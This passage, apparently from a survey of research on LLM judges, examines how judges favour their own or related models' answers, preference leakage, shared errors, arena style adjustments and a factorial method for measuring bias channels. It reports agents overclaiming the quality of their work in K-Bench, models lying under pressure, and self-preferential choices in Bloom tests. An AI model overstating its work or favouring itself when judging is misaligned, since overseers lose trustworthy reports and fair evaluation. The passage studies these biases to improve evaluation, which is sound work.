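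The tests of perplexity and recognition covered only open-weight models, so they excluded GPT-5, the judge with the largest measured bias. GPT-4 was likewise left out in 2024.

### How much judges favour their siblings

Pombal and colleagues also report a family version of the ratio, whose numerator covers the judge's relatives. They define it as excluding the judge's own answers, but their figures suggest that it includes them, as the family figure of Ansari and colleagues does. For GPT-5, whose only relative in the study is GPT-oss-120B, the ratio was 11.9 on LiveCodeBench. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failed tests, 5.49 times its rate for GPT-oss-120B, which was therefore 6.9%. Averaging these two rates and dividing by the rate for unrelated models gives 11.9. Using only the rate for GPT-oss-120B gives about 3.7.

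Even the 3.7 figure may have little to do with model family. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5 wrongly passed 6.1% of the tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed, almost as high as its rate for GPT-oss-120B, which is from its own family. GPT-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are both good at programming, so their failures are harder to catch than those of most other models in the comparison.

The HealthBench scores allow a cleaner comparison because they are reported separately for each judge and author. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B's scores for two larger models in its family were 8.5 and 5.8 points above the five-judge reference on a 100-point scale. But a shared developer doesn't guarantee a higher grade: GPT-5 and GPT-oss-120B, both from OpenAI, scored each other 1.5 and 2.0 points below the reference, respectively.

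### When the author learned from the judge

Two models from different developers can also be closely related, because developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger one. They may then use that stronger model, or a relative of it, as the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues studied whether this gives the trained model an advantage in *Preference Leakage* (2025, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026).

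The data generator is the model that writes the training answers, and the student is the model that learns from them. The data generator and the judge can be the same model, one can inherit from the other by being trained from it or on its output, or they can belong to the same family.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral 7B and one of Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training, because that training might already have included another model's answers. The three models that wrote the training answers then compared the trained models' responses to two sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

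The leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on the same two students:

leakage score = ½ × [(*W*₁ − *M*₁) ÷ *M*₁ + (*W*₂ − *M*₂) ÷ *M*₂]

*W*₁ is the win rate that judge 1 gives its own student, and *M*₁ is the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. *W*₂ and *M*₂ are the same figures for judge 2 and its student.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8%, for an average of 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%, for an average of 54.05%. Each judge therefore rated its own student 9.15 percentage points above the two judges' average for that student. The score is the mean of these two gaps, each divided by the corresponding average: ½ × (9.15 ÷ 45.95 + 9.15 ÷ 54.05), or 18.4%.

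The score can't show which judge is responsible, because a fair judge paired with a very biased one would produce the same gap. A score near zero shows only that the judges agree, and they could share a preference for the same student. The researchers therefore had three people compare answers to 100 of the questions. Gemini showed the strongest bias toward its students relative to these human choices, and Llama showed the weakest.

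Averaged over both sets of questions, the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair was 23.6% with the Mistral students and 27.9% with the Qwen students. The corresponding scores were 16.4% and 21.9% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% and 1.7% for GPT-4o and Llama. In a later test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scores of 10% to 15% when paired with GPT-4o or Gemini, and close to zero or negative when paired with Llama. Leakage was therefore common in these experiments, but some pairs showed little or none.

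### Results by relation

The researchers varied the relation between data generator and judge using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between data generator and judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

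In the inheritance tests, a student trained on the judge's answers wrote the training data for a second student. The second student never trained on the judge's own text, but it received almost the same advantage. The prompts could differ between the two rounds of training, so the second student did not simply inherit the judge's answers to particular questions.

The family tests used the same students but different judges. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the same-series test, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged the other. The much lower score in the second test may reflect its judges' weaker resemblance to the data generators. But those judges are also older and weaker, and noisier verdicts produce a smaller gap even if a judge's preferences are the same.

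The score also depended on the training method. When GPT-4o and Gemini supplied only preferences between pairs of existing answers, it fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. Putting four of their answers in the student's prompt, without any training, gave −2.7%. In another experiment, the researchers replaced part of the data with answers by people or a mixture of other models. The score rose with the share of the data that still came from the judge, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

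### Why hiding names cannot remove this bias

The judge usually can't tell from a student's name which model wrote its training data, so hiding the name removes little relevant information. The advantage comes from the answer itself. A classifier reading the text identified which of the three models had generated the student's training data 82.4% of the time, against 33% for guessing. But the judges recognised their own students' work only 41% to 53% of the time when asked about single answers and 30% to 52% with pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They evidently favoured features of the text that they could not link to an author.

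Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove style, formatting or distinctive wording, one at a time. For GPT and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without style, 9.8% without formatting and 11.2% without distinctive wording. For Llama and Gemini, it fell from 18.8% to 14.6%, 14.5% and 18.2%, in the same order. Form therefore seems to account for part of the advantage, but much of it remained after each rewrite. Some of the rest may come from standards that the student learned from the judge, such as what a good answer should include.

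The researchers also tested remedies on pairs of answers that people had already judged, using GPT-4 as the judge. They measured the difference between its rates of error for and against the related model. This difference was 17.8 at the start and rose slightly with two of the remedies, to 18.3 when the judge was warned about bias and to 18.7 with paraphrasing. Estimating the bias from similar examples with known human verdicts, then adjusting the judge's scores, lowered it to 7.3. An appendix describes these pairs as GPT-4's answers against those of its students, so this test may measure self-preference more than leakage.

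There is a little evidence that leakage affects public rankings. AlpacaEval 2.0 used a GPT-4 model as its judge. It placed three Vicuna models that had learned from GPT output an average of 1.33 places above their rank on Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes. It placed the judge itself one place higher. With so few models, other differences between the two rankings could easily explain this.

An evaluator who wants to avoid leakage needs to know what each model trained on, but developers seldom disclose this. Choosing a judge from a different company does not rule out leakage, because the judge's output may be in the student's training data. Shared training data can also hide a bias. The two models that Chen and colleagues trained on the same conversations favoured themselves less, but both could still have an advantage over a model with different training.

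### Judges that make the same mistakes

Two models can resemble each other in what they get wrong, even if they write differently. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this resemblance with multiple-choice questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option. Expected agreement is how often they would do so if they were just as accurate but otherwise unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 36% of the questions (0.6 × 0.6) and both wrong on 16%. When both are wrong, they would pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time, which adds 5.3% and brings expected agreement to 41.3%. If they agree on 70% of the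 questions, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.413) ÷ (1 − 0.413), or 0.49. A value of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would.

Nine judges then marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions as correct or incorrect, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. Accuracy explains part of this pattern, because accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to agree with capable judges. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

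In one case, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A likely reason is what Mahbub and Feng called shared belief. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will tend to accept mistakes it would make itself.

The effect also appeared between models from different families, although the analysis included pairs from the same family. A judge from another developer may therefore still overlook the same errors. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The models they studied date from 2025 or earlier, but if the trend has continued, finding an independent judge has become harder.

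Human experts can supply a reference that does not depend on any model's beliefs. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) uses physicians' annotations as the reference because an automated judge itself needs validation. A researcher can then compare how often a judge accepts wrong answers from another model in its family with how often it accepts equally subtle mistakes from models in other families.

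## What evaluations in use hide and what still gets through

Public leaderboards and benchmarks must handle every leakage channel at once, and most start by hiding the models' names. What else they can hide depends on what the grader needs to see. A voter comparing chatbots needs to see only two answers, but a judge of an AI agent may need to open every file the agent produced.

### Two anonymous answers and a vote

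*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a voting site like Chatbot Arena in October 2026 to rate ten models that AI agents had trained from the same base model. Each visitor asked a question, got two anonymous answers and voted for one answer, a tie or "both are bad" before the site showed the models' names.

Even when an arena hides model names, a model can name itself in an answer, for instance when a visitor asks who made it. Nobody can tell afterwards whether the name changed the vote, so an arena that wants blind votes has to discard the vote, even if the model gave the wrong name. Software can search the answers for names of models and companies, but it can't detect when a visitor recognised a model by its style.

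Huang and colleagues also discarded votes from people who hadn't had time to read both answers. As an attention check, they mixed in comparisons in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of 102. In the first round, 1,291 of 1,685 ordinary votes remained after the checks. These checks catch careless voters, but someone who recognises a favourite model and votes for it would pass them all.

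### Adjusting the ratings for style

Arena voters tend to choose longer answers. In the first round of RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. That share rose from 57% when the two answers were similar in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

To account for this, Huang and colleagues followed the method of Arena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena. They added style terms to the Bradley-Terry model, which turns pairwise votes into ratings:

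log-odds that A beats B = (*R*ₐ − *R*ᵦ) × ln 10 ÷ 400 + *c*₁*z*₁ + *c*₂*z*₂ + *c*₃*z*₃ + *c*₄*z*₄

*R* is a model's rating in points. If two answers have the same style, a 100-point lead gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance of winning. The four *z* terms describe how the answers differ in length, headers, list items and bold passages. For length, the researchers divide the difference between the two token counts by their sum, then standardise the result so that one unit is one standard deviation across all battles. They estimate the coefficients, *c*, and the ratings together from the votes.

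Suppose two models have equal ratings, and A writes 600 tokens while B writes 200. The difference in length divided by the total length is 400 ÷ 800, or 0.5. If this ratio has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.4 across battles, *z* is 1.25. With a length coefficient of 0.394, A's log-odds of winning are 0.49, and its predicted win rate rises from 50% to 62%. With a coefficient of 0.169, it rises only to 55%. If A's rating were 100 points lower than B's, the larger coefficient would raise A's predicted win rate from 36% to 48%, almost cancelling B's lead.

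Huang and colleagues estimated the coefficients separately for two rounds of voting. Between the rounds, the agents retrained their models using the first round's votes. The table sets these estimates, with their 95% intervals, beside the values Arena published in 2024:

| Votes | Length | List items | Headers | Bold passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 2024 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
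| RSI Arena, first round | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) |
| RSI Arena, second round | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

In Arena's data, length accounts for nearly all of the style effect. In RSI Arena, list items matter much more, and the coefficient for bold text falls from 0.223 to about zero within days, though the two intervals overlap, so the fall could be due to chance. The estimates are based on only 795 and 1,096 votes, and long answers usually contain more lists and bold text, so it is hard to separate their effects.

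Adjusting for length and formatting can change which model leads. Without the adjustment, NVIDIA's version of the model had 1,134 points in the second round, and the version that GPT-6 Astra had trained had 1,041. With it, the two were about level at 1,054 and 1,061. But when the researchers arranged 65 extra battles between them, NVIDIA's model won 39 and the Astra-trained model won 18. Some of those battles involved web search, which the ratings exclude. The contrast still shows that the adjusted rating estimates how people would vote if both answers had the same length and formatting, rather than how they voted on the answers they saw.

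Even after the adjustment, models that wrote longer answers tended to have higher ratings. The correlation in the first round was 0.72, down from 0.78 before the adjustment. The adjustment may be too weak, or the longer answers may have been more complete. Results for the model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained suggest that completeness matters. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508 between the rounds, and its adjusted rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's model to 35 below.

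### Bold text in a French arena

A much larger set of votes comes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models. It measured only what each model had written by the time the person voted.

When the analysis included only formatting, each standard deviation of extra bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning. This fell to 11.0% when the researchers added length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure. If two answers would otherwise split the vote evenly, these increases mean win rates of 54.6% and 52.6%. Vocabulary variety had a stronger association than bold text, at 16.8%, although voters can't see it at a glance.

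The analysis gives every model its own rating. Without these ratings, the figure for bold text in the full analysis would have been 29.1% instead of 11.0%, because models that use a lot of bold text also win for other reasons, and the analysis would have credited those wins to the formatting.

Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The live site uses a narrower adjustment for length and formatting. When the researchers switched it on in July 2026, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 fell from 2nd to 28th.

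To test whether adjusting for formatting makes a ranking more accurate, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw and adjusted rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well than the raw one with all seven. Its rank correlation with the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, was 0.703, compared with 0.717 for the raw ranking. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly better with four versions of Arena's ranking. None of these differences was statistically clear, and the Epoch comparison didn't include GPT-5.3, whose rank changed most after adjustment. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings because they can't tell from the data which is better.

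### Why style control doesn't test recognition

A positive coefficient for bold text may arise because voters find bold text easier to read, because careful models use more of it, or because it helps voters recognise a model they like. The coefficient would be the same in each case. Classifiers can identify with high accuracy which model wrote an arena answer, but that doesn't show that voters use the same information.

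Much of the effect of recognition would not appear in the style coefficients. Suppose voters recognise model X in all its answers and, because they like its developer, choose it 55% of the time over equally good rivals. The Bradley-Terry model would raise X's rating by about 35 points. The style coefficients could stay the same, and the adjusted ranking would still contain the whole bias.

RSI Arena offers some evidence that style can affect votes even when voters don't recognize the model. The agents had only just trained the ten competing models, so visitors had never used them before. List items still had larger coefficients than on Arena, where people vote on widely used chatbots. But visitors saw the models' names after each vote, so a frequent voter could have begun to learn each model's habits.

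Compar:IA makes recognition easier by letting users choose which two models compete, as they did in 19% of the decisive votes. The site still hid which answer came from which model, but these users had only two known candidates to tell apart. In battles with random pairs, the association with bold text was 12.4%, compared with 11.0% in all battles, so users who knew the candidates don't seem to explain the advantage of bold text. This is weak evidence against recognition, because users who identify a model may vote for or against it.

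Zilinskas and colleagues propose an experiment in which an arena randomly adds or removes formatting while keeping the content the same. This would show whether formatting changes votes. The arena could also test whether voters recognise the models by asking them, after they vote and before it shows the names, which model they think wrote each answer.

### Hiding the author of an agent's work

An agent's work contains many more clues about which model produced it than a chat answer does. For K-Bench (August 2026), Brueckner and colleagues gave nine models the same 178 requests, which users had sent to K-Dense Web, a commercial research service. Each model could run commands, write files and search the web. Three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Qwen 3.8 Max) then scored all 1,602 runs from 0 to 10. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 were also among the nine models tested.

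The judges had to see most of what each agent had done, because a polished final answer can describe an analysis that the agent never ran. They opened an average of four output files per run. The researchers removed explicit signs of identity from everything the judges saw, but each kind of material still contained clues:

| What the judge saw | What the researchers hid | What could still differ between models |
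|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Names of models and companies | Wording, length, formatting |
| Record of commands, searches and errors | Names, cost per token | Choice of tools, amount of checking |
| Output files | Names in the text and in directories | Coding style, number and kind of files |

The working record may be the most revealing of the three. Claude Opus 5 checked its own work an average of 23.9 times per run, compared with 0.58 times for Gemma 4 31B. GPT-5.6 Sol used a source-checking tool in 34% of its runs, and Gemini 3.6 Flash never used it. A judge could identify a model from these habits only if it knew them, and nobody has shown that judges do. But the researchers couldn't have hidden the habits without also hiding evidence of how well each model worked.

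### What remained after the blinding

Brueckner and colleagues then measured how much the two competing judges still favoured their own runs:

self-preference = (judge's score for itself − judge's score for the others) − (other judges' score for it − other judges' score for the others)

GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own runs an average of 7.90 and the other models' runs 5.06, a gap of 2.84. The other two judges gave Sol's runs an average of 8.10 and the other models' runs 6.09, a gap of 2.01. The difference between the two gaps, 0.83 points, is Sol's self-preference. The same calculation gives 0.11 for Grok 4.5.

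The formula removes a judge's general severity only if the judge is equally severe with every model, and Sol wasn't. It scored the strong models much lower than the other judges did but the weakest models only slightly lower, probably because those models' scores were already near the bottom of the scale. This makes Sol look less severe with its rivals than it was, so 0.83 is probably too low.

A fairer comparison leaves out the three weakest models. Sol scored the four remaining models from other companies an average of 1.53 points below the other judges' scores. It scored its sibling, GPT-5.6 Luna, only 0.43 below, so Luna gained 1.10 points relative to those four, which matches the figure in the study. By the same calculation, Sol's own runs gained 1.32 points.

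This was enough to decide first place. Sol averaged 8.04, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 7.61, but the other two judges both ranked Opus first. Sol gave Opus 6.40, while the others gave it 8.15 and 8.29. Brueckner and colleagues consider the top ranking unresolved and suggest that a future edition should exclude competing models from the panel or outnumber them with neutral judges.

The scores don't show that Sol recognised its own work. The judges also tagged faults in each run, and the most common was overclaiming, which means overstating the quality, completeness or certainty of the work. Setting those tags beside Sol's scores suggests another explanation:

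| Model | Sol's score minus the other judges' average | Assessments that include the overclaiming tag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.21 | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.43 | 9.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | −1.21 | 27.5% |
| Kimi K3 | −1.53 | 31.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.56 | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −1.82 | 32.6% |

Sol was most lenient with itself and its sibling, the two models that overclaimed least. A judge that marked down overclaiming more heavily than its peers would produce much the same pattern even if it couldn't tell who wrote each answer. But Sol made a third of the overclaiming assessments itself, so a bias in favour of its own family could have affected both columns. Recalculating the tag rates from the other two judges alone would remove that overlap. If the pattern remained, much of Sol's apparent favouritism could be a difference in standards, which blinding would not remove.

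### Comparing a model's work with an expert's

The GDPval benchmark (Patwardhan et al., 2025) compares a model's work on professional tasks with a human expert's. The grader sees two finished documents, spreadsheets or presentations without being told who made them. The most important thing to hide is therefore whether a person or a model did the work.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reused 220 of these tasks with an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The researchers masked the identity of both candidates, balanced their positions, and used the same software to extract their content and make images of their pages. The judge needs those images to assess a slide or a chart, but the layout may also suggest whether a person made the work.

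If a judge could tell human answers from model answers, it is hard to predict which it would favour. Judges preferred answers labelled as human-written in the study by Marioriyad and colleagues, but preferred model-written text in the one by Laurito and colleagues.

The judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. This check also can't rule out same-family preference, because it covered only the model GLM 5.2, and one of the five models under test, Gemma 4 31B, comes from Google like the judge. Zeinali and colleagues also compared the judge with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, and the three agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of verdicts. Comparing Gemma's win rate under each of the three judges could reveal whether the Google judge favors it.

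### When the judge's own family wins

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, February 2026) tested how 24 models behave under pressure, for example whether they lie to avoid admitting a mistake. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the conversations on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude models came first, second and fourth, with GPT-5.2 third, which raises an obvious concern that the judge favored its own family. Petrova and Burden report that they checked for this bias and found it negligible.

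How reassuring this is depends on how large a bias would have to be to matter. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 4.66 and GPT-5.2 scored 4.53, so a bonus of 0.13 points for Claude models would produce that gap even if the two models were equally good. A family average could also hide a bias towards one member. If Opus added 0.2 points to its own score and took 0.1 from each of the other two Claude models, the family average would not change.

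Comparing a judge with other LLM judges would miss any preference that all of them share. Petrova and Burden also compared the judge's scores with human ratings of 50 conversations. The scores correlated at 0.84 and differed by 0.54 points on average. This shows good general agreement, but the comparison is too coarse to detect a bias of 0.1 points. People and the judge also often gave different reasons for similar scores. They agreed fairly well on what a model had done right but very little on what it had done wrong.

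Checking the judge also can't show whether the test material favours one model family. Petrova and Burden generated some of their scenarios with Bloom and Petri, two Anthropic tools, and used developers' system cards to help choose which behaviours to test. People reviewed all the generated scenarios. If the remaining material still matched what Anthropic trains Claude to do, Claude would score well with any judge, and replacing Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge would not reveal the bias.

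### What Bloom calls self-preferential bias

The tool Bloom writes and runs tests for a behaviour that a researcher describes. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure "self-preferential bias", which is different from the self-preference of LLM judges despite the similar name. The test gives a model a subjective decision in which one option is connected to the model itself. A second model reads the conversation and scores how strongly the first favoured that option, from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

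Gupta and colleagues ran three sets of 50 conversations with each of four Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias, and the four models ranked in the same order as in Anthropic's earlier test. Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias when it could reason for longer because it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, rather than choosing more evenly between the options.

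This limits what we can learn about grading from the test. A model can decline to judge itself only if it knows which option is its own, and a blind judge doesn't know that. Bloom's test more closely resembles the situation of the coding agents that chose their own company's model as a judge, and those agents showed no meaningful favouritism when they graded code. Anthropic tested whether Claude scores a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. That test is more relevant to grading, although it too measures only the effect of labels.

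In Bloom's test, the researchers also told the grader which model it was reading about, because it couldn't recognise self-preference otherwise. The grader in their comparison of 16 models from several companies was Claude Opus 4.1. If it was lenient towards Claude, the Claude models would appear less biased than they are. Gupta and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between Opus 4.1's scores and human ones, but on only 40 conversations, about three for each of 12 behaviours. Since the identity has to stay visible, the practical safeguard is to have models from other companies, or people, score the same conversations.

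## Combining the tests to measure and remove one channel at a time

A real evaluation may contain a label, a recognisable style and a revealing prompt layout at once, and their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. To find out how much each channel contributes, a researcher has to test them in different combinations, in what statisticians call a factorial experiment.

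### Three switches and two kinds of judge

Each switch has one setting that hides the author and one that can reveal it:

| Switch | Hidden (0) | Revealing (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Label, *L* | No statement of authorship | "Your own answer" or "another model's answer" |
| Style, *S* | Rewritten by a model with no other role | Original wording and formatting |
| Layout, *P* | Every answer in a user's turn of a fresh conversation | The judge's own answers in the assistant's turn |

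Three switches make eight combinations. The same answers appear in all eight, so easier questions or better answers can't explain a difference between combinations. Each combination also needs related judges, which wrote some of the answers, and unrelated judges, which wrote none and come from other developers.

In each combination, a judge's favour for its own answers is its gap between those answers and the rest, minus the unrelated judges' gap, as in K-Bench. One regression estimates this for all eight combinations:

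score = version + judge + own × (*g*₀ + *g*ₗ*L* + *g*ₛ*S* + *g*ₚ*P* + *g*ₗₛ*LS* + *g*ₗₚ*LP* + *g*ₛₚ*SP* + *g*ₗₛₚ*LSP*) + error

"Version" gives the original and rewritten forms of each answer separate quality levels, so a clumsy rewrite that lowers every judge's score doesn't count as bias. "Judge" is how harshly a judge scores, estimated separately in each combination. "Own" is 1 when the judge wrote the answer.

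The coefficient *g*₀ is the favour that remains when all three switches hide the author. Showing only the label adds *g*ₗ, showing only the style adds *g*ₛ, and showing only the layout adds *g*ₚ. The interaction *g*ₗₛ is negative if label and style together add less than the sum of their separate effects.

To measure same-family preference, the researcher adds a matching set of terms for answers by other models in the judge's family. This requires several models from each developer, as Żatuchin recommends. If the labels are model names, the models' reputations can also influence unrelated judges, so the design needs false labels too.

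Judges that compare pairs should see each pair in both orders and be allowed to declare a tie. *BayesJudge* proves that we can't infer from forced choices how often a judge sees no difference. For example, a 60–40 split could come from a judge that always has a preference, or from one that finds 90% of pairs equal and guesses unevenly on those.

The researcher should also report how many verdicts in each combination depend on the order of the answers. If a neutral layout made a judge follow position more often, the judge's measured favour would shrink even if its preferences stayed the same. The effect can be large. Awuni and colleagues measured a same-family lift of 6.7 points over all pairs but 21.1 points among pairs with a consistent winner, although those pairs are a selected group.

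### Why each answer has to appear in two styles

A researcher might hope to skip the rewriting and separate style from quality statistically. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that this is impossible when every answer has its own quality level and a fixed style. Their model is

log-odds that A beats B = *θ*ₐ − *θ*ᵦ + *c*(*x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ) + *κ*

where *θ* is an answer's quality, *x* is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is plain, *c* is the judge's taste for elaboration, and *κ* is the advantage of coming first.

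Suppose a judge chooses an elaborate answer over a plain one 73% of the time, averaged over order, which is a log-odds of about 1. The elaborate answer may be better by 1, with the judge's bias toward elaborate answers, *c*, at zero, or the answers may be equally good, with *c* at 1. Raising *c* and lowering the quality of every elaborate answer by the same amount leaves every predicted verdict unchanged, so more comparisons of this kind can't help. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the comparisons contained no information about *c*, and 26 times as many comparisons added none. The verdicts could determine *c* when the same content appeared in both a plain and an elaborate version, because the two versions shared one quality level.

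The style adjustments on public arenas avoid this exact problem because they give each model one rating, and a model's answers vary in length. But they have to assume that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones.

The regression with three switches makes a weaker assumption than Xu and colleagues do, because it allows the rewritten version to be worse. It therefore can't measure how much all judges favour a style, only how much more the judge that wrote the answer favours it.

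### When either cue is enough

Suppose a judge adds 0.6 points to any answer it identifies as its own, and either the label or the style is enough to identify it. These invented figures show its favour in each case:

| | Rewritten style | Original style |
|---|---|---|
| Label hidden | 0 | 0.6 |
| Label shown | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the label and the style each identify the author, hiding only the label or rewriting only the style leaves the bias unchanged, while doing both eliminates it. An evaluator who starts with the full prompt and tests only one change at a time might therefore wrongly conclude that neither channel matters.

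Adding each channel separately to the blind prompt overestimates the total bias instead. Adding only the label raises the favour by 0.6, and so does adding only the style. These sum to 1.2, twice the bias that the full prompt produces.

Both comparisons are valid, but they test different things. Removing a cue from the full prompt shows whether that repair alone would help, while adding the cue to a blind prompt shows whether it could cause bias by itself.

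The researcher can divide the total between the channels by averaging each channel's share over the two orders of removal. Removing the label first attributes 0 to the label and 0.6 to the style. Removing the style first reverses the figures. Each channel's average is 0.3, and the two averages add up to the total of 0.6. This average is called the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a group's gains among its members.

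The Shapley values don't show how the cues work together. Suppose the prompt calls an answer "Model 3" and a file header says which company made Model 3. Neither cue alone identifies the author, so removing either one eliminates the bias, but the Shapley value again assigns half of the bias to each. An evaluator therefore needs the whole table to choose a repair.

No published experiment seems to have crossed labels with style in this way, but some results are consistent with labels and style being redundant cues. Showing model names barely changed self-preference in the medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, where judges read answers in their original prose. The label "your own" raised scores in the experiments by Chae and colleagues, where judges saw either no prose by the models or prose in a uniform style. The two studies also used different labels and tasks, so redundancy is only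 one possible explanation.

Redundancy may also exist inside a model. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written each of 40 summaries, half its own and half by people. Altering the model's activations strongly changed its answers, but mainly when applied outside the summary. The paper suggests that the signal is spread over several partly redundant features of the context.

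### From a raw gap to channel estimates

The numbers in this example are invented. Judge X scores answers from 0 to 10 with all three switches on the revealing setting. It gives its own answers an average of 8.4 and the others 6.6, a raw gap of 1.8. The unrelated judges give X's answers 7.6 and the others 6.7, a gap of 0.9. The remaining 0.9 of the raw gap is X's bias toward its own answers.

Repeating the calculation in every combination gives these values for the favour:

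| Layout and style | Label hidden | Label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral layout, rewritten | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Neutral layout, original | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Revealing layout, rewritten | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Revealing layout, original | 0.70 | 0.90 |

With three switches there are six possible orders of removal, and the Shapley value averages over all of them:

| Channel | Added to the blind prompt | Removed from the full prompt | Shapley value |
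|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Style | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Layout | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sum | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The favour falls from 0.90 in the full prompt to 0.20 in the blind one, so the three channels together account for 0.70. Only the Shapley values add up to 0.70. Label and style overlap, and their interaction in the regression, *g*ₗₛ, is −0.20, while the other interactions are zero. The Shapley value subtracts half of that overlap from each, which lowers the label effect from 0.40 to 0.30 and the style effect from 0.30 to 0.20.

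The raw gap of 1.8 therefore consists of 0.9 that also appears in the unrelated judges' scores, 0.3 from the label, 0.2 from the style, 0.2 from the layout and a remainder of 0.2. The 0.9 may include a preference that all the judges share.

The remainder may come from familiar wording, shared standards, agreement with the answer's claims, or style cues that survived the rewriting. The researcher can check for surviving cues by asking judges to guess the author in the blind combination and calculating the blinding index. If X still recognises its own answers, part of the remainder comes from clues to authorship in the text.

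The estimates also help an evaluator decide what to remove. Hiding the label and using a neutral layout lowers the favour from 0.90 to 0.50 without altering any answer. Rewriting lowers it by another 0.30. But if rewriting also removed X's clear structure, and the unrelated judges' gap fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the evaluator would lose 0.3 of the difference in quality to remove 0.3 of bias. It would then be better to keep the original answers and change the judges.

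### How many models and trials

Adding models usually improves the estimate more than adding trials. Żatuchin gives this formula for a complete table in which *k* models write descriptions and judge one another's:

standard error of *g* = √[(*σ*² + *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) ÷ (*k* − 1)]

Here *p* is the typical share of choices that go to the model's text, *n* is the number of trials for each pairing of judge and author, and *σ* is the variation between pairings that more trials don't remove. The table uses his values of 0.7 for *p* and 0.037 for *σ*. The last column is the chance of detecting an own-model term of 5 percentage points:

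| Models | Trials per pairing | Total trials | Standard error | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 5,000 | 0.025 | 66% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 0.020 | 81% |
| 5 | 3,000 | 75,000 | 0.019 | 85% |
| 8 | 200 | 12,800 | 0.019 | 86% |
| 10 | 200 | 20,000 | 0.016 | 92% |

A test using eight models with 200 trials per pairing does as well as one using five models with 3,000 trials per pairing, and it needs only about a sixth as many judgments. Żatuchin warns that the chances of detection could be off by about 10 percentage points, because he estimated the variation from little data.

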